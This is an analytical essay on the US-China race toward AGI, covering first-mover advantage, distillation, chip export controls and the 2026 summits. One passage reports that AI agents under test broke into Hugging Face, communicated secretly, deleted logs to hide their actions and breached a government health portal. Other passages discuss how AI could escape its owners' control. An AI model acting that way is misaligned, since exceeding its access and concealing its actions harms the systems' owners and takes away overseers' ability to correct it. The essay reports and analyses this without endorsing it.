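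Fearon does allow for a smaller military prize. AGI could help its owner take land from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross the ground. The advantage of being first might then be brief, though a leader who cared a great deal about Taiwan would not consider it small.

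He expects the worst effects of AGI to come from individuals and small groups, who could use it to make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys trust. Both countries would face these dangers whichever built AGI first, so the dangers increase the harm from a catastrophe but not the prize for winning the race.

### Growth, standards and the advantage of using AGI well

Economic growth may be the most likely part of the prize. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it down. But growth comes from using a technology, and the country that invents it may not use it best. Katzke and Futerman, who expect a decisive advantage only from superintelligence, acknowledge that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its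 economy than from leading its development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. Fearon explains why adoption takes time. Even if AGI designed an excellent drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, retrain the soldiers and make thousands of small decisions about which they disagree, and more computing power would not reconcile their interests. His example of a successful early adopter is Azerbaijan, which used drones it had not invented to help it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

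AGI could shorten this delay because, unlike electricity, it can help with its own adoption. A system capable of most cognitive work could plan a factory and train the staff. This is the best reason to doubt the historical comparison. But if the second country got AGI a few months later, AGI would speed up adoption there too, and the larger gains might go to whichever country had more factories and more people willing to use it.

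The evidence on standards is thinner, but it suggests that influence won by being first can fade quickly. Meta gave away its LLaMA models for others to build on, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said that this spread the company's values and standards and helped to secure American leadership. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, from early 2024, gives some support to this claim, reporting that the Chinese start-up 01.AI had topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some of LLaMA's technology, and that other Chinese companies also relied on LLaMA. By July 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of their own that ranked among the best in the world, as Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Standards probably last longer where changing them means replacing expensive equipment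 than they do for open models, which are fairly easy to replace.

### How fast does a lead leak away?

In early 2024, Chinese and foreign insiders told journalists that China was at least a year behind in generative AI, and one investor put the gap at two to three years. Eighteen months later, Tobin wrote that China was quickly closing the gap. Some of that progress came from China's own engineers and from heavy state support, including nearly $100 billion since 2014 for a fund to develop the chip industry. A follower can also catch up by obtaining the leader's work.

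The most direct way for a rival to catch up is to steal the leader's model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the product of an enormous investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where a company at level 5 could withstand a determined attack by a major power. They doubt that a few months of work would raise AI companies to level 4 or 5.

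Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. They add that extreme security has drawbacks, because constant surveillance may put off talented researchers, and a project concentrated in a few guarded places is easier to destroy in a single attack. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model and people who can improve it.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, which requires no break-in. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which NDTV published in November 2026. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples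 in two languages to train a model from Alibaba.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges since late 2024. Many requests went through resellers that helped the companies get around American geographic restrictions. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

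China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to discuss the issue. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also complained that the United States was using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests.

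The ministry has a point about the double standard. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But defending distillation as normal comes close to conceding that Chinese companies do it. It is harder to establish how much they gained from it. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September, so some details must be wrong. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what these companies learned from American models and what they discovered themselves.

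The size of the prize depends more on the limits of distillation than on its legality. NDTV explains that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore keep a follower close behind the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

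It also works only on models the follower can query. Engadget describes Fable as a public model with some of the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. A government could protect more of its lead by keeping the best systems private altogether, but its companies would lose sales and users, and spies could still steal the weights.

In the RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that no substantial gap is likely to open between the major powers. They add that a country with a temporary lead would be too unsure of its size and duration to attempt anything dramatic. Their view is reasonable as long as leaks keep pace with progress. But in the top row of the earlier table, a rival that got each of the leader's advances only three months late would still be behind by a factor of 17 near the end of the year.

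### When is it better to come second?

Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first. China could use espionage to obtain the results and then try to use the technology more effectively. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a private laboratory's AGI.

An earlier example valued first place at 100 and second place at 20, which made racing worth 16 to each country. If imitation raises the value of second place to 80, racing is worth only 4. An expected loss of 10 from catastrophe is then enough to make mutual restraint stable, though it was not enough before. If the winner also spends 30 points on research that the other country can copy for free, first place is worth only 70, less than the 80 for second place, and neither country has any reason to hurry.

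Letting a rival build AGI first and then copying it works only if the winner leaves the follower free to copy. A country that expects its rival to use a few months' monopoly to disable its data centres cannot plan on catching up afterwards. It also cannot learn from the first AGI's failures if that AGI escapes control and does lasting harm to everyone. Coming second is therefore most attractive when the prize for coming first is modest and the first failures are survivable, but people who expect a decisive prize reject both assumptions.

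### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They identify three dangers that would follow: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power inside the winning country.

They argue that the leader faces a dilemma. If its rival can steal the research, the lead disappears, but if not, the rival faces permanent subjection and has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

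Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader, and reject them all. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then the leader has no need to race against it. The leader might hide its progress, but the rival would notice so large a project from its use of electricity, chips and researchers. The rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time for safety.

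The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. A rival could steal part of the research and stay only a little behind, or it could fear the outcome but decide that attacking a nuclear power would be worse. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, especially while politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make a government as desperate as the United States was when it risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

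Mueller expects the obvious costs to deter large attacks. He is less sure about sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks, because a government might hope to carry them out without being caught. Belief in a decisive prize therefore makes sabotage a serious prospect and war a possible one. (The later discussion of measures covers sabotage as a deliberate policy.)

As noted earlier, an AI able to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner, which makes a loss of control more severe. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive prize also makes a loss of control more likely. To be decisive, the winner's AI has to beat both the rival's army and its AI, which probably requires extremely rapid progress near the end of the race. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

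The claim about severity is hard to dispute, but the claim about likelihood depends on how fast a country pulls ahead. It could in principle do so slowly and keep control. Katzke and Futerman argue that its rivals would see this coming and interfere, and that slow gains would spread abroad. Past leaks support their second point.

The same military advantage also creates a danger of concentrated power. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services that controlled such an AI could overpower fellow citizens as easily as it could a foreign enemy, which would make a coup far easier. A race increases this danger because secrecy and haste leave little room for public oversight. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

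The risk that AGI would concentrate power in a few hands is a strong objection to the idea that democracy would be safe if America won. It is a weaker reason to expect restraint, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power. A president or party leader could count the power as part of the prize. The risk would deter them only if they feared that somebody else, such as a general or a company's chief executive, would end up in control.

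Even a government that accepts all of this might race if it distrusts its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cares only about survival, it will build the superintelligence.

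A decisive prize implies grave danger, but AGI could be gravely dangerous even if building it first brought no decisive advantage. An AGI that couldn't disarm a nuclear power could still help terrorists make a pathogen. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the case for restraint is stronger, because the prize is much smaller than supporters of racing believe and much of the danger remains.

### The prize that leaders believe in

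Governments will make this choice before anyone knows how large the prize is. Mueller therefore argues that peace depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Fear that a rival will soon be capable of a successful first strike can start a war even if the strike would fail. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel a strategic desperation similar to the one that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

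Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He doubts that the US government could do much to lower expectations even if it tried, because companies have more influence over how people see AGI, and bold claims help them attract investment. President Trump has instead raised expectations, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A Chinese leader who took him literally would have to assume that the United States would keep racing even if China stopped.

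## Are the United States and China both racing to AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if reaching AGI first is the main aim of its AI policy. Both governments want to lead the world in AI, but it's much less clear that either has made AGI the goal. A Chinese leader who took Trump's slogans literally would overestimate how single-minded American policy is, and many Americans may be making the same mistake about China.

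### What is the United States trying to win?

The Biden administration came closer to an AGI race than its successor has. Its officials increasingly believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three co-authors. The administration responded by trying to cut China off from advanced chips.

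The Trump administration constantly talks about a race, but it usually means something broader than a race to AGI. The first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's measures include removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Department of Defense. Some of the president's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan has dismissed the idea as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, also an adviser, said that winning means a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. A country can do that by selling chips and software, without building AGI. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in July 2026 that America should be "the No 1 superpower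 in artificial intelligence", which could describe either a race to AGI or the broader contest.

American companies are more clearly racing to AGI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say that democracies need to build it before authoritarian states do. Private investment in American AI has reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's latest AI Index (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's longer-term development goals.

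Washington mostly lets these companies set their own direction, but on 12 June 2026 it placed Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later lifted. According to NCUSCR (2026), a non-profit that promotes US-China exchanges, this was the first time the government had controlled a frontier model itself rather than the chips it runs on.

American companies are racing to AGI, and the US government is removing obstacles for them without agreeing that AGI is the goal. The distinction may not reassure Beijing much, since an AGI built by OpenAI or Anthropic would still be American.

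### What does Beijing want from AI?

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by then and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, such as manufacturing and health care. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of current Chinese strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it.

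China has practical reasons for these priorities. Its population is shrinking and ageing, so it wants robots to take over the work of people who retire, and digital versions of big-city specialists to treat patients in poor rural areas. *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (enikos.gr), a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, contrasts these uses with the American industry's interest in AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds a political motive, which is that Chinese officials want AI at every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

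The state plays a much larger part in China's AI industry than in America's. Economists estimate that government-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more. One technology park near Beijing offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Comparing only private investment therefore exaggerates the American advantage. Still, RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies and thinks the state has wasted some resources, for instance by allocating chips inefficiently.

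A government determined to reach AGI first would probably concentrate its chips in one programme. China is building a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres, but Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise it for AGI. This is better evidence that China is not racing than the lack of any mention of an AGI programme in its planning documents. A government could easily leave a secret programme out of an industrial plan, but it would struggle to hide the transfer of huge numbers of chips from companies already short of them.

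### Adoption is a different contest

In the economist's version of the AI race, the contest is over who uses AI best. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on things other than the pursuit of AGI. Transformer quotes him listing efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products.

Competition over adoption and exports gives a country less reason to take desperate risks than a race for a decisive prize does, because the gap between first and second place is much smaller. The country with the second-best factories still benefits from them and can win back customers next year.

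But the two contests overlap. Better models attract more customers, and the same chips can train a new system or run an existing one. A country that had already put AI into its factories and armed forces could also use AGI sooner. An American who expects AGI within a few years might therefore worry about China's push to adopt AI even if Beijing has no plan to build AGI first.

### How far behind is China?

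Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress with a single capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap between US and Chinese AI models narrowed in the first half of 2026 and then seems to have widened. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but by mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes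 technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. It also cited an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

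The gap between the best American and Chinese models can look small or large when expressed as a percentage. Stanford's index put it at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. But in November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, a lead of 38%. The tests measure different abilities, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret because it shows how long the follower takes to reach the leader's earlier level. All these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever either side is keeping private.

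A gap of this size gives China a reason to hurry, because it is behind the United States but close enough that hurrying might let it catch up.

### Is China holding back by choice?

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to get there first, "at any rate in public". Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world. A government that accepted their view would have less reason to put all its resources into ever-larger language models.

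Several of China's leading companies nonetheless say they want to build AGI or go beyond it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with AGI as a stage along the way. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such contrary evidence only in a footnote, citing an NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, in 2026 DeepSeek set out to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in AGI, while Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of its stock-market listing on AGI. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. That would be a step towards the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

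Chinese officials also appear to see AI as urgent. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a top Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and in February 2026 he told entrepreneurs and officials to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. In Mint's view, Beijing takes the dangers seriously but intends to catch up first.

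These facts show that China is trying hard to catch up, but not that its government is racing to superintelligence. A country can want models as good as America's for commercial and military reasons without believing that those models will decide which country dominates the world. Companies' ambitions are also weak evidence of a government's aims. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has as much reason as any American company to promote what computing power will achieve. The sums are also smaller. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

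China might be spending less on AGI because it can't get enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals. According to a speaker at a debate reported by IT Brief UK, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company never lacked money and that the chip bans held it back. If scarcity explains most of China's restraint, China might race as soon as it has enough chips. Its present conduct is therefore good evidence that it has no crash programme now, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in five years.

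One observer has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If their government thinks the same way, it will have less reason to race, because it will expect a smaller prize for coming first, but also less reason for caution, because it will see less danger of losing control of AI. Persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence is possible could therefore make them more competitive or more cautious, depending on whether they believed more in the prize or the danger.

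### Who promotes the story of a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that American-linked actors construct and promote almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. He and his co-authors give an early example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that rules on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

They find that the companies telling this story have often wanted something from the government. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won contracts worth up to $249 million.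 Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests claimed it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters assume that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk. Abiri answers that a country that gives up safety rules for speed makes a lasting sacrifice for a technical lead that lasts only months.

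Companies on opposite sides of the debate over chip exports both appeal to competition with China. Anthropic cites the Chinese threat as a reason to restrict exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. This suggests that competition with China can be used to argue persuasively for almost any policy in Washington. Claims about China can still be true when the people making them profit from them, and Transformer accepts that some of those people are sincere.

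The best argument for assuming that China is racing is that nobody in Washington can see what Beijing intends. In most of the models, a country gets its worst outcome when it holds back while its rival races, and a government can change its plans faster than its rival can recover a lost lead. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

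Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans keep finding reasons to expect China to pull ahead even though its models remain months behind:

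| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are returning home | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
| China generates about twice as much electricity | It lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into useful computing |
| China has more data | Laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese |

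Qian's criticism doesn't refute Amodei's argument, since a seven-month lead might be too short to give up. But it shows how caution can become a permanent excuse to keep racing. If people who want a bigger lead can't say how big it must be, no evidence about China would persuade them to slow down. They would also need to say what they expect China to do if the United States held back, because the trust needed for restraint (a probability above g/c) depends more on that response than on what China is doing now.

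### How a mistaken belief can start a real race

Suppose neither government wants to race, but one believes the other does. The mistaken government removes safety rules, spends more and tries to slow the other down. The second government sees this and speeds up to protect itself. The first takes this as proof that it was right, and both are now racing because of a belief that was false at the start.

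The mistake lies in forgetting one's own part in the rival's behaviour. In an invented example, American leaders think it 70% likely that China would hold back if they did, and they need to be 64% sure before they hold back themselves. They tighten controls on chips, and China then pours money into making its own. A China bent on racing would certainly have done this. The Americans' conclusion depends on how likely they think a restrained China was to do the same:

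| Chance that a restrained China would react this way | American confidence in Chinese restraint afterwards | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, because anyone would replace a lost supply | 68% | Hold back |
| 20%, because only a racer would spend so much | 32% | Race |

Chinese investment will destroy trust among leaders who don't see their own policy as threatening. If they did see it that way, the same investment would leave their trust almost intact.

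Parts of this spiral have already happened. American fears of an AI race took hold after China published its 2017 plan, which was about leadership in AI generally. In January 2025, Sacks said DeepSeek's newly released R1 model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. He drew a similar lesson from Kimi K3 in July 2026, arguing that the United States couldn't risk slowing down with excessive regulation, though K3 had dropped to ninth place two months later.

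American rhetoric has also had some effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes the related difficulty of convincing Chinese officials that "AI safety" isn't another name for holding China back. The column quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety will understandably assume the worst.

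The evidence is much stronger for the American half of the spiral than for the Chinese half. Rendall and colleagues say that the race story could provoke a Chinese dash for superintelligence, not that it already has. China did set out to lead the world in AI, which helped start the spiral, but treating that ambition as a race to AGI was doubtful.

### What do chip controls signal?

American supporters of export controls see them as a way to gain time. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which American companies design and which mostly come from Taiwan. Without them, China should fall further behind, and Amodei argues that the larger lead would let democracies slow down. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, and the Trump administration extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier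 rules.

The American chip controls look like containment to Beijing. They are also evidence that the United States is racing, since racing includes trying to slow a rival's developers. In July 2026 Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint interprets as a veiled reference to the controls. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and it is trying to replace American chips with its own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered.

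Washington has also sent mixed signals. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture, because a state in an all-out race would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. David Sacks, however, has defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese AI dependent on American hardware. A Chinese official could therefore read the H200 decision as a concession, a commercial favour to Nvidia or another way to try to win the race.

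By November 2026 the government had tightened its rules again, for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result. This weakens Triolo's 2025 view that the controls couldn't hold China back. But American companies had also made distillation harder and released much stronger models, so the controls may only partly explain why the gap widened.

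If the controls work, they strengthen both interpretations. Americans gain the time they said they needed, and Chinese leaders have more reason to believe that the United States intends to keep them behind. The controls would look less hostile if the US government said how far ahead it would need to be before slowing down, but Qian found nobody in Washington who could say.

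## How has leaders' fear of AI changed, and have their policies followed?

A bigger American lead would make a slowdown possible, but leaders would slow down only if they feared what their companies were building. Roussel and colleagues argue that experts, voters and governments have all become more worried since 2023, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. If they are right, policy should also have become more cautious since then.

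### What became of the warnings of 2023?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government. In November 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. The British and American governments also set up AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them.

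The letter failed to make any leading laboratory pause. Trump revoked Biden's AI policies in January 2025, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) describes most of his administration's next steps as attempts to reduce regulation. The institutes survived, but in 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States also stopped supporting the international approach of Bletchley. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), by September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was warning that talks must not "drift toward global governance", and Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

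Roussel and colleagues infer from the new institutions that fear of losing control already drives state policy. But an institute costs little and doesn't slow AI development, so a government might create one even if it thought the danger was small. What a government is willing to give up is better evidence of how afraid it is. Most of their examples also come from Western countries, so they provide little evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

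### Spring and summer 2026

Fear of AI returned to American policy in April 2026 because of new models' hacking ability. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and OpenAI announced a similar system. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says these models reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

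In May, Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. China's government said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a new dialogue on television, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, but the White House did not confirm one. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither side's official account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

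Later that month the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing advanced models, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

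Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to models with dangerous hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, and Mondaq attributes the cut to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Even 90 days would have delayed only a model's release, because a company can keep developing its next model during government testing.

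Xi became more explicit about the danger at about the same time. In June he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who studies China's AI strategy, says loss of control now comes up more often in official Chinese speeches and documents.

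Also in July, about 700 AI agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had found a way to communicate secretly, and they edited and deleted logs to hide what they had done. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

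The break-in was a real but limited loss of control. Trump had signed his order a month earlier, mainly because of what people might do with AI, so the break-in did not prompt the change in American policy. It had a clearer effect on talks with China. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that one country's AI agent breaking into the other's computers would be a likely reason to use a hotline between the two governments. If agents like OpenAI's entered a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

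A hotline reduces the risk that an accident starts a war, but it doesn't make the accident less likely. So far this fits Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race. His model also allows for such a disaster to make the United States hesitate or China hurry, but there is little sign that the incident did either. Chan says China watched the incident closely and is growing more worried about losing control of AI.

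### September's alarm

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A senior safety researcher there estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He also promised that, whatever its competitors did, Anthropic would have outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents.

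Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they agreed with his concerns. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons and that the company had discussed pausing some tests.

Trump replied the next day that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also called the warnings a hoax and compared them to warnings about climate change. China's foreign ministry also criticised the warnings, saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI.

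But that same week China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected what Xi's government thought in private. That is one official's opinion of another government, so it deserves some caution. Still, the head of an intelligence service had little need to invent a threat to the Party to impress foreigners, and the article is consistent with what Xi had been saying since June.

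### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi came to Washington on 24 September and said in his opening remarks that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for each government to alert the other to AI incidents. At Trump's request the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, although China's foreign ministry still called it AI in its own account.

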